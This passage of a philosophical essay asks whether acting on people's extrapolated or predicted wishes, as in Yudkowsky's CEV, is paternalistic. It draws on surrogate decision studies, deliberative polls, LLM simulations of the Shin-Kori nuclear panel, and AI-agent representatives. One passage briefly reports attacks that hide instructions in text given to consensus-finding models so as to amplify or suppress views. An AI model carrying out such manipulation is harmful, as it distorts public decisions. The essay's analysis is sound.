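The charge of paternalism gets stronger the harder it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, a difficulty Yudkowsky calls "distance." In Arbital's simplest example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but you find none in the refrigerator and bring lemonade because you think she would ask for that if she knew there was no juice. You have acted on an extrapolated preference, but hardly anyone would call it paternalistic. You haven't taken away any option she had, and she can send the lemonade back.

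If you pour away the poisoned juice without telling her, you interfere with her choice without her consent and for her own good, so your action meets Ben-Moshe's definition of paternalism. It can still be right, for a reason John Stuart Mill gave in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, you may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

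Mill's example depends on there being no time for a warning. If you can tell your friend about the poison, it is worse to pour the juice away and say it has run out than to tell her, although she goes without juice either way. On Cholbi's account in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), paternalists do wrong by putting their own judgment in place of someone else's. You leave the decision to your friend's judgment if you tell her about the poison, but not if you steer her by hiding that information.

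Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that people's choices deserve respect as well as their preferences, even when the choices rest on a mistake, because we act in the world through our choices. If you break a vase you couldn't have seen, you aren't to blame, but perhaps you should still pick up the pieces because you broke it. On this view, the choice we override by stopping the man at the bridge deserves some respect, though less than his preference does.

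Grill gives extra weight to people's existing preferences when those are informed and coherent. His view gives you a reason to act on your friend's preference not to be poisoned, because she already has it. It gives you no obvious reason to extrapolate and act on a preference she would acquire only after years of study.

Now suppose you tell your friend that the juice is a week past its date and might upset her stomach, and she says she'll risk it. She knows the risk and minds a stomachache less than you do, so pouring the juice away would replace her end with yours. If she instead refused to believe that the juice contained a deadly poison, pouring it away would again correct her means, and few people would let her drink it. Real refusals often mix the two. Mr. R. may be wrong about what life on a ventilator would be like, or he may know what it would be like and not want it.

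If an AI acted on what a person's remote future self would want, the person couldn't even understand its reason. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our remote future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can comprehend. He thinks an AI should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he doesn't think it should fill their lives with cheesecake. He wanted our remote future selves to have a strong power to prevent actions and a much weaker power to require them.

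That difference would prevent many grand schemes, but it offers less protection against paternalism, because paternalists often work by stopping people. If a machine stops a man from throwing out his own cheesecake, and nobody can explain the reason to him, he has a stronger complaint than a smoker whose doctor hides his cigarettes. The smoker can at least understand and dispute the doctor's reason. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this too. He could imagine turning the world over to a volition that nobody understood, but he would want a comprehensible reason to do it.

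### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky argues that one human shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and have evolved too strong a tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". He allows for exceptions, such as parents and children.

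Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to an AI. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie. The genie tries to explain why his wish is dangerous, but Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him. He concludes that humans and genies need different precautions.

The example shows that a very powerful machine shouldn't do whatever people insist on. But the genie could simply refuse, leaving Fred as he was. A pharmacist who won't sell Fred poison hasn't taken over his life, and she doesn't need to work out what he would want after years of reflection. So the example supports vetoing disastrous wishes, whereas CEV would also act on wishes people don't yet have.

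Some of Yudkowsky's reasons for deferring to a friend also apply to an AI. It might extrapolate much better than a human friend could, but beyond short distance its extrapolations would be hard for anyone to check. The AI needn't have evolved an urge to meddle, but the people who write its definition of extrapolation have. Both reasons concern only how often the helper gets things wrong. If Fred's refusal should count partly because it is his life, then even a perfectly accurate genie with no urge to meddle would wrong him by ignoring it. And an AI that acts for all of humanity is in some ways more like the politician than the friend, since Fred can't escape it by finding other friends.

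One of Yudkowsky's correspondents was uncomfortable that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarians are right about coercion, he was wrong to design a starting procedure that allows it. But he thought programmers who wrote a bill of rights into the AI would be taking over the world, and he guessed he would get at least three of ten rights wrong. He expected humanity's extrapolated wishes to produce a bill of rights on their own.

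Yudkowsky also denied that CEV would have any moral authority, and said that if he disagreed with it, he would have no obligation to change his mind. This avoids part of what Berlin feared, because Fred can at least say that the AI has overruled him. But in the same answer, Yudkowsky called it silly and even harmful to argue with your own extrapolated volition, since you would be arguing against where you would otherwise have ended up. Someone who believed that would find it hard to take Fred's protest seriously.

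### Does it help to idealize everyone?

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), the political philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that an act is paternalistic if it aims at a person's good and rests on a negative judgment about their ability to run that part of their life well, even with the relevant information. The act doesn't have to restrict anyone's liberty. On this account, you can tell Fred where the diamond is without insulting him, but you do insult him if you decide that he would choose badly even if he knew.

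Defenders of CEV can point out that it applies to everyone, since the AI would also extrapolate what its builders would want. If paternalism is insulting because it treats some people as inferior to others, applying CEV to everyone might remove the insult. But Quong doesn't think paternalism requires a comparison between people. You can believe that a friend lacks the willpower to quit smoking without believing that you have more. Similarly, CEV could still involve a low opinion of each person's judgment even if it treats everyone the same way.

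Cholbi disagrees, because he thinks a paternalist always claims to be better placed than the other person to get them what they want. That makes universal idealization look a little better, since no human would claim to be better placed than any other. Everyone would defer to a machine instead. People would remain equals, but each would still lose control over part of their own life.

Equal treatment is also less reassuring if some people's views change far more than others'. Suppose extrapolation reverses 2% of the builders' answers to questions about their own lives and 30% of everyone else's. The builders would nearly always get what they asked for, while other people would often be told that they would really want something else. Such a gap is plausible, since the surveys of political knowledge found larger information effects among poorer and less educated people, and Khader warned that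 outsiders are too quick to see defective preferences in people who face hardship.

A large gap isn't necessarily insulting. More old drivers than young ones fail eye tests, but a driver who fails can tell that he can't read the sign. People usually have no such way to check an extrapolation. The builders would also choose what it tests for, and like the political quizzes, it might leave out whatever they don't know themselves. So it isn't enough for builders to follow the same rule as everyone else if they wrote the rule and it rarely corrects people like them.

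### Patients who can't answer

Doctors already act on predictions of what people would want. If a patient can't make decisions and has left no instructions, a surrogate, usually a relative, has to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains the two main legal standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to reconstruct the decision the patient would have made, out of respect for the patient's autonomy. If there isn't enough information for that, the surrogate does what would be best for the patient. The orthodox view allows only this best-interests standard for people who have never been able to make such decisions, like infants, because they have no autonomous choice to reconstruct. This view is awkward for CEV, which would extrapolate what small children want along with what everyone else wants.

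Surrogates are often wrong about what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes. A review of planning for dementia care, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

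Even high accuracy can be misleading. For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answer:

| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient didn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96%. But a doctor who assumed everybody wanted the drug would have been right in 195. Of the five patients who didn't want it, the surrogates identified only one. The surrogates scored well mainly because nearly all the patients wanted the same thing.

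Shalowitz and colleagues tested a general rule of this kind. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment only if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. But the rule uses no information about the individual's values. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that nobody would, so it is wrong about anyone who would. Some cultural and religious groups have different wishes about treatment at the end of life, so the rule could repeatedly be wrong about the same people, which can be unfair to them even if it matches surrogates on average.

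Information about the individual may help. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports on a prototype built with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, which *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes as at least as good as typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. Earp and colleagues want to train a language model on material from or about the patient, such as interviews, emails and health records, but they haven't yet finished and tested one.

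Earp and colleagues want the model to follow a patient's deeper values, even where he would have chosen otherwise. Suppose a man's morbid fear of needles kept him from agreeing to intravenous drugs while he was competent. Once he is unconscious, they would give him the drugs if this fits his deeper values. This goes beyond adding information and resembles Yudkowsky's condition that we "were more the people we wished we were". Treatment may well be what the man would have wanted. But his doctors had to accept his refusal while he was competent, so relying on the prediction gives him less control than he had when he could decide for himself.

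Treating him isn't paternalistic in the ordinary way, because he is unconscious and has no present decision for the doctors to override. The question is harder when the patient is awake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who prizes her intellect and asks doctors not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music. Ronald Dworkin would give priority to what she wanted when she could still run her own life. Others think her present wishes keep their authority as long as she still values things. Working out what her earlier self would choose doesn't settle whether that choice should override her present wishes.

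Patients may also care about who makes the decision. Suppose a woman wouldn't want a ventilator if she were in a coma, but cares even more that her daughter should decide. If doctors relied on a computer's correct prediction instead of asking her daughter, they would follow her wish about the ventilator but go against the wish she cares about more. Mainz (2023), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, considers this objection at least as strong as earlier ones based on autonomy, though perhaps not strong enough to rule out using such predictions.

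Small studies suggest that people who welcome a prediction as advice may still not want it to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences, but a common theme was that surrogates should decide how to use it. Earlier research had found strong support among patients as well. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* asked about 20 members of patient advisory councils whether AI should make treatment decisions on its own. Their average answer was 1.38 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5.

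A hospital can avoid much of the problem by asking patients in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting competent people record whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to make decisions for them. Earp and colleagues want patients to choose beforehand, where possible, which of their data a model may use. Doctors have to guess because the patient can't tell them, whereas CEV would use predictions for billions of people who are able to answer. So the medical case for prediction applies to CEV only for people who can't speak for themselves or who have asked for their wishes to be predicted.

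### Agreeing to the method

A man hands a friend his car keys before a party and tells her not to give them back if he has been drinking, whatever he says. If he gets drunk and she refuses to return them, he can hardly call her paternalistic, because she is doing what he asked. Cholbi agrees that consent removes the charge of paternalism. Defenders of CEV could give the same answer if people agreed to let reflection overrule their present wishes.

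In a 2022 project, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 US online workers on how society should settle moral disagreements. Respondents said whether each of seven methods, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking for a long time, would produce good policies. They answered both in general and for a future society where everyone was well-meaning, better educated than today's professors and much smarter than anyone now alive. On average they approved of all seven methods, and their approval was higher for the future society.

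Then they had to suppose that a method, as used in this future society, reached the opposite of their own view. Their approval fell, and it fell further when the view was about abortion. But on average they still approved of every method except relying on friends and family, even though more than 80% thought it unlikely that they would change their minds on a moral belief within ten years.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people might support an AI that follows a method of reflection instead of anyone's current moral beliefs. That is encouraging for CEV, but the evidence is weak. The sample wasn't representative, and people tend to agree with survey statements. Most respondents also expected each method to move society a little closer to their own views, and the more strongly they expected this, the more they tended to like the method. The survey didn't mention AI. Respondents who approved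 of thinking for a long time were probably imagining people doing the thinking, and their favorite method was democracy.

Consent to CEV would also be much broader than the deal about the car keys, which covers one risk for one night. People would be agreeing, possibly forever, to outcomes that nobody could describe to them. Yudkowsky does include a way out: the system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against having extrapolated wishes put into effect. But this depends mainly on whether the AI predicts that people would object on reflection, so someone who changes her mind and wants to leave has no guarantee that her actual objection would be enough.

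One person's consent doesn't cover anyone else. If 90% of humanity agreed to CEV, about 800 million people still wouldn't have agreed. The majority might be entitled to go ahead, as majorities often are in politics, but it couldn't claim that the others had consented.

### Would they have agreed?

Defenders of CEV might say that the holdouts would consent if they knew more. But that consent is hypothetical, and even a perfect prediction of it wouldn't be enough to justify acting on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on using predictors for children, separates the question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that we should act on the answer.

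Ronald Dworkin thought that a hypothetical contract was not a contract at all, even a weak one. Suppose you would have sold me a painting for $100 on Monday, before you found out that it was valuable. That doesn't entitle me to make you sell it at that price on Wednesday. Showing that you would agree after another year of study wouldn't entitle me to either, just as predicting that Abram would forgive Romeo's debt didn't cancel it.

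Yet hypothetical consent does seem to matter when a surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger. In a 2017 article, David Enoch suggests that this is because autonomy includes both having the last word about your own life and living by your deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give you the last word, but it can show that a treatment fits your commitments. If you are unconscious, acting on those commitments may be the most anyone can do to respect your autonomy. But if you are awake and refuse treatment, a doctor who relies on hypothetical consent instead is taking the last word away from you.

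The same reasoning would allow someone who finds arsenic in the near well at midnight to lock the pump, because the villagers are asleep, all of them would agree if they knew, and somebody might drink before breakfast. In the morning, they can look at the test result and decide for themselves what to do about the well.

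## Should people do the thinking themselves, or can it be predicted for them?

The villagers can settle the matter of the arsenic over breakfast, because one test result is all they lack. Most public questions take longer, and few people have the time to study them. A government that wants considered views can ask some people to do the thinking, or it can try to predict where their thinking would lead. There are several options between an ordinary poll and full extrapolation:

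| Method | Who does the thinking | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Snap poll | Each respondent, briefly | Their own answer |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, for a few days | The briefing, the discussion, and the answers before and after |
| AI representative | A program that has interviewed the person | What it wrote in their name |
| Simulated deliberation | Programs that stand in for a sample | The transcript, and the result if somebody also convenes a real panel |
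| CEV | An AI's model of everyone | Nothing directly |

The regression models of informed opinion also predict what people would think, but they estimate only the effect of knowing more, whereas a simulated deliberation is meant to reproduce how people affect one another.

### A few days of discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and send everyone a briefing with both sides' arguments. The participants then meet, usually for a weekend, to discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the same survey in private and don't have to reach agreement.

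Opinions can change a great deal. Texas electric utilities held several of these polls in the late 1990s, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019, about 520 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%.

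In 2017, South Korea used a deliberative poll to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start, 57.0% of panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction. This rose to 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2% after a three-day session. The panel recommended resuming construction, and the government did so.

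The discussion mattered more than these figures show, because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Many people made up their minds, and they split in much the same way as those who already had.

A deliberative poll measures what people want after reflection, and nobody has to specify which changes of mind count as improvements, because the participants change their own minds and can say why. The organizers still have some influence because they write the briefing and pick the experts, but both sides can read the briefing and object to it.

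For the rest of the country, though, the result is a prediction of what they would think after the same experience. With 471 people on the panel, chance alone could shift it by 4 or 5 percentage points. The random selection is fair in a limited way. If the organizers could reach everyone equally easily, each of South Korea's roughly 42 million adults had the same 1 in 84,000 chance of getting one of about 500 seats, but people who weren't drawn had no influence. A government that followed a panel against the wishes of most voters would overrule them in favor of opinions they don't hold. It could avoid this by publishing the panel's reasons and then holding a vote.

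Althaus's doubt that anyone can become well informed in a few days applies to the panel too. This objection is weaker for a single decision than for politics in general. To judge two reactors, a person needs to know their cost, their safety and the alternatives, and can ask an engineer about anything the briefing left out. The objection is stronger for a question like how much authority to give AI, where even the experts don't know what will happen. But it is also a problem for predicting considered opinion. If no group of citizens has ever thought about a question for long enough, nobody has a record of such thinking to train a prediction on or test it against.

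### What people say about AI when asked once

AI developers mostly ask for quick reactions. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts and explained their choices. To compare their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses by the Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

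The 80% figure is less reassuring because the reasoning model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Its agreement with people may partly reflect that training rather than a match between the Spec and their views. OpenAI also turned the disagreements into proposed changes without asking participants whether it had understood them correctly, and its own staff decided which changes to adopt.

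Participants judged each case in isolation, so they could, in OpenAI's example, rate responses to a request for erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI concluded that better methods would need more context and more time for deliberation. In a follow-up on the same prompts, it analyzed how strongly people felt about particular criteria. Positive ratings meant "do this", negative ones meant "avoid this", and the size of the number, up to 10, showed how much they cared. These ratings don't show whether people would keep their preferences after hearing arguments against them.

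Letting people answer in their own words reveals more, but doesn't make them think for longer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyzes short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, averaging 40 words each, and describes them as "top of mind" preferences. 49% asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for. But some of these people meant that AI should cite sources, others that it should follow experts, and a few that it should offer unpopular views. An AI that always followed the experts would disappoint many of them. Respondents also disagreed about whether AI should act like a human.

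Meta and Stanford University asked a similar question in a 2023 deliberative poll of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, most participants accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users were informed. That condition might satisfy many people on both sides, but someone who can only rank four responses can't propose it. But participants may have held this view before they talked, so the result doesn't show that discussion produced it.

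In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want powerful institutions and AI systems to be guided by considered judgments. They define a person's will as the final judgments the person reaches by deliberating, across all possible futures, and they picture humanity's will as a table with a row for every human being. They leave open how to combine the rows into one decision. Even if everyone alive spent every weekend in a deliberative poll, they could fill in only a tiny part of the table, so most of it would have to be predicted.

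### Training a machine on human discussions

In March 2023, Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment research, suggested a way to do this in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He presented "A proposal for importing society's values" as a step toward CEV using language models, and as a personal idea rather than OpenAI's plan. He pointed out that chatbots already have to decide whether to refuse requests for racist jokes and what to say about abortion, and that AI may later help decide which research to pursue and which drugs are safe enough to approve.

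Under the proposal, small groups that represent society would first discuss such questions with help from AI. Researchers would record the discussions and train a language model on them. When a new question came up, the model would simulate a discussion among similar people and output the views they held at the end. It could do this for thousands of questions and many different groups, at a small fraction of the cost of bringing people together.

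This is much less ambitious than CEV, because it imitates what people conclude after days of discussion, not what they would conclude if they knew far more and had thought for years. It is also easier to test. Researchers could record 200 real panels, train the model on 180 of them, and have it predict the majority view in the other 20. If it got 19 right, they would have some reason to trust it on similar questions, but 11 would be hardly better than tossing a coin. They couldn't run this test on a question that people would need a century to think through.

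Language models can already predict some of what individuals want now. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from the two main candidates' 67 proposals. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule that assumed left-wing volunteers always preferred Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers always preferred Bolsonaro's. This is useful for learning what people think about policies nobody has asked them about. But these are predictions of present preferences, and a model could get all of them right without being able to predict how a person would respond to a good argument.

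### Sending an AI to the meeting

On Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), each AI agent represents one user, whereas Leike's simulated citizens would not represent anyone in particular. The agent interviews its user and takes notes. It checks for open discussions at an interval the user chooses and joins those for which it judges its notes good enough. There it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a joint statement, and ranks all the agents' proposed statements. The site combines the rankings by comparing statements in pairs, and the winner becomes the group's position until new rankings change it. Users can edit everything at any time, and the site then recalculates the result.

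This gives people a kind of control that CEV doesn't. If Ana's agent writes that she supports the reactors, she can read the opinion, delete it and write her own. But she can only correct a mistake she notices. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one, even though the site sends a weekly email that points out a recent action to review. Low and colleagues can't tell how many of the others were satisfied and how many never looked. When a user corrects her agent's notes, the correction affects only what the agent does from then on, so she has to fix its earlier contributions one by one.

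The agents also tend to write similar opinions. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within the same discussion, with identical texts scoring 1. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with more notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't, but the results suggest that when an agent lacks information about its user's view, it partly gives the opinion the language model would produce for anyone.

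That would be a problem for equal say. Suppose 100 people send agents to a discussion about speed limits. Forty agents have good information about their users' views, which split evenly. The other sixty have no useful information and use the model's default answer, which favors lower limits. Lower limits win by 80 to 20. Each person has one agent with one vote, but the company that trained the model has had more influence than all 100 people together, because the model's default determined 60 votes and the users' views determined only 40.

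A user who never attends the discussion also misses the chance to change her mind. She may read the winning statement later and find it convincing, but Low and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the discussion or something else changed a user's views. Habermolt therefore mostly combines the preferences that people bring to it.

### Could AI have predicted the Shin-Kori panel?

Jang and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean research university KAIST, tested whether simulated citizens would behave like the Shin-Kori panel. With each of six language models, they built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. They chose the records so that initial opinions, sexes and ages matched the panel's. Each agent received a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors.

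The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated in 83 groups of six. In each of three rounds, every agent read the discussion so far and spoke once. The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction among those who took a side. The last column comes from a control experiment without debate.

| | At the start | After information | After debate | After monologue |
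|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The simulations went wrong before the discussion began. Agents built from the same kinds of people started between 29% and 89% in favor of resuming, depending on the model. Information then moved the real panel slightly toward resuming, but moved the agents toward halting in five of the six models. After the debate, all six simulations had a majority for halting, so a government that relied on any of them would have abandoned the reactors. Ignoring the discussion and repeating the first survey's 57.0% would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the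 closest simulation missed it by 10.1.

The agents reproduced some of the real differences between political groups in South Korea. When two groups in the real survey, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than 5 points, the models identified the more favorable group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. But their estimates of each group's support were off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

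The control experiment tested whether the agents were responding to one another. Each agent still spoke three times but could see only its own earlier remarks. If the agents had been changing their minds because of one another's arguments, the results should have differed from those of the debates. In four models, they differed by less than 3 points, and the largest difference in any model was 9 points. Much of the change that looked like persuasion could therefore happen without the agents seeing one another's arguments.

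Reading the transcripts would not have revealed this. In a related set of debates about environmental and family policy, Jang and colleagues had two other language models score the quality of the discussion. Monologues scored at least as well as debates on giving reasons, appealing to the common good and showing respect. An official who found a simulated debate thoughtful would therefore have learned little about whether it predicted anything.

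In another test, agents read an argument against their own position, and the researchers varied only who had supposedly made it. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous remark, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. All six models gave less weight to an argument attributed to a fellow participant than to the same argument without a label. This is a serious flaw in a simulated deliberation. If only one villager remembers that the near well stands in a burial ground, the others need to listen to her.

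The researchers repeated the test with an invented name for the plant, in case recall of the real case had led the agents astray. All six models had answered correctly, when asked directly, that the panel recommended resuming. With the invented name, no model got more than 2 points closer to the panel, and three got further away.

Telling each agent what its real counterpart had answered in the first survey worked better, raising the final results to between 43% and 54%. But this was mostly because the agents stuck to the side they had been given. This method makes the simulation more accurate by bringing it closer to the original poll, which leaves little reason to simulate a discussion.

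The test has important limits. Five facts about a person leave out most of what shapes an opinion about nuclear power, and three rounds of short remarks are a poor substitute for three days with experts, moderators and time to ask questions. The organizers never released individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare totals but not check whether the models had correctly predicted who changed their minds. The test covered only one poll on one subject. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and several were their developers' cheaper versions.

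Nobody trained these models on records of real deliberation either, which is the central step in Leike's proposal. The test therefore counts against the shortcut of describing a citizen to an ordinary chatbot and treating the result as public opinion. A model trained on hundreds of real panels might do much better. To show this, its builders would have to test it on panels it had not seen and beat the simple forecast that nothing will change.

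Officials could keep testing such a model after they started using it. If they simulated panels on 100 questions a year, they could also convene real panels on ten of those questions, picked at random so that the model's predictions couldn't depend on which ones would be checked. This would cost a tenth as much as convening a real panel on every question. It would reveal a general decline in accuracy, but could miss an error confined to a few questions.

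### Would an accurate prediction be enough?

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue against letting language models make democratic decisions, even if the models become accurate. They think a democracy's most important job may be to let people with conflicting values and interests live together in relative peace. For that, the people who lose a decision need a reason to accept it. Anyone can understand a majority vote and see that their side got fewer votes. If a language model predicts what the public wants, the losers can't inspect how it reached its answer, reproduce the answer, or rule out tampering.

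Tampering is a realistic worry. Gudiño-Rosero also studied attacks that hide instructions in the text a model is given to find a consensus. These attacks can amplify some views and suppress others. Many people would have a reason to try one if the decision to finish two reactors depended on a model's output.

A defender of AI representatives could reply that the final count can still be simple, since each agent could cast a public vote and anyone could add them up. But the losers would then have to trust millions of separate predictions instead of one. If everyone checked their own agent's vote before the count, the result would be close to an ordinary election, but experience with Habermolt suggests that most people wouldn't check.

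Lazar and Manuali also object that AI representatives treat preferences as fixed. A designer could partly address this by interviewing people again periodically. But people also change their views when they meet opponents and see the matter from the other side, and Lazar and Manuali think this is valuable in itself as well as for the better preferences it produces. If Ana's agent and her neighbor's agent reach a compromise for them, Ana and her neighbor may understand each other no better than before.

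Taking part in decisions may also make people better at governing themselves. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* discusses Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them because jurors learn to take responsibility for a decision. On this view, replacing a jury with a prediction of its verdict would defeat much of its purpose, even if the prediction were perfect.

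This is a good reason to keep juries, but it is little help in choosing how to decide a national question. Only 471 people took part in the Shin-Kori process, so it made almost nobody in South Korea a better citizen. An ordinary vote includes everyone but requires very little of them. A country that wanted all its citizens to learn from deliberating would have to give them many more decisions to make, probably local ones. The argument is also about what makes citizens better, not what they owe one another, and a decision can be fair even if nobody learns anything from it.

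Lazar and Manuali do see a role for language models in public debate. Models could translate and simplify official documents, help people find information and moderate online arguments. They could also summarize the thousands of comments a government receives on a proposal, provided somebody tests whether the summaries leave out unusual views. For example, a summary of comments on a new road might report the most common complaints but miss the objection from the family that most needed to be heard, whose house the road would destroy. All of these uses help people think and leave the decision to them.

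The case for having people do the thinking themselves is strongest for decisions that the state enforces on everyone. Its supporters accept that equality and authorization matter much less for a chatbot's conversational manners. For a question like how often it should apologize, a decent prediction of what users would say may be good enough if they can change the setting.

### Who checks a prediction that no one can verify?

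People can check a prediction about next month's panel against what happens, but they can't do this for a prediction of what humanity would want after centuries of growth. In that case, they can only inspect the future that the AI intends to create.

Arbital uses the ancient Greeks to show why inspecting the prediction is risky. Suppose they write a program to extrapolate their wishes and look at the result before they let the program act. They see a future without glorious deaths in battle, are horrified, and discard the program, even though it worked. But if they refuse to look, a flaw that none of them foresaw could lead the program to turn their world into paperclips. Builders who look can catch disasters, but they will also be tempted to change anything they dislike.

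Yudkowsky's Last Judge is an attempt at a compromise. The judge may only say yes or no to the predicted outcome, so the programmers learn only that answer. Arbital suggests that the judge might even sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no description of the rejected future gets out. Repeated checks would still weaken the protection. If the programmers revised the system after each refusal, judges who held out for a kind of outcome that comes up once in 100 attempts would get it after about 100 attempts on average.

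Limiting the judge to one bit restricts the judge's power but provides no better grounds for using it. Anyone can recognize a world of paperclips as a failure, but it is much harder to tell a faulty extrapolation from a correct one that reaches a repugnant conclusion. A Greek judge would have got this wrong. The judge can only compare the predicted future with what seems acceptable today, so one person's present preference could override the extrapolated preferences of everyone on Earth. People who support CEV because they distrust present preferences would then be relying on one for the most important decision.

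### A veto for the builders

The judge is there mainly to catch errors. Arbital also considers what the builders should do if the extrapolation is correct but they hate the result. In what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem, 90% of humanity, even after all the improvements, would want a world where they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. The problem assumes the 90% care enough about this to win even under rules that let a minority concentrate its influence on what matters most to it.

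Its solution is to let the project's contributors check the result, though not by looking at it. The procedure has several steps:

1. The AI extrapolates what everyone on Earth would want.
2. It separately extrapolates what the contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and this group accepts or rejects the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out those parts of people's extrapolated wills that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to.
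4. The contributors' extrapolated selves accept or reject the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

Arbital tries to prevent strategic behavior in this check. The AI would ignore any wish to influence the check, and the contributors' extrapolated selves would have to consider only whether a result was too horrible to allow, not whether refusing it might get them something better.

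A serious argument for the veto is that the artificial people would have the most to lose but have no vote, since they don't exist yet. Being fair to the 90% can't require the builders to help them torture someone. Arbital adds that the people left out in the third step have no good complaint, because if they think it is all right to act without regard for others, they can hardly object to being treated the same way. It also denies that fairness obliges the contributors to run a machine they would regret having built.

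But the case for CEV began from the idea that the people who build the AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Under this procedure, only they could block what the rest of humanity would want, and those who contributed more would have more say. If one investor made 60% of the contributions and a weighted majority decided, that investor's extrapolated self could reject the result alone. A farmer who had never heard of the project would have no say in the check, even though the outcome would affect her.

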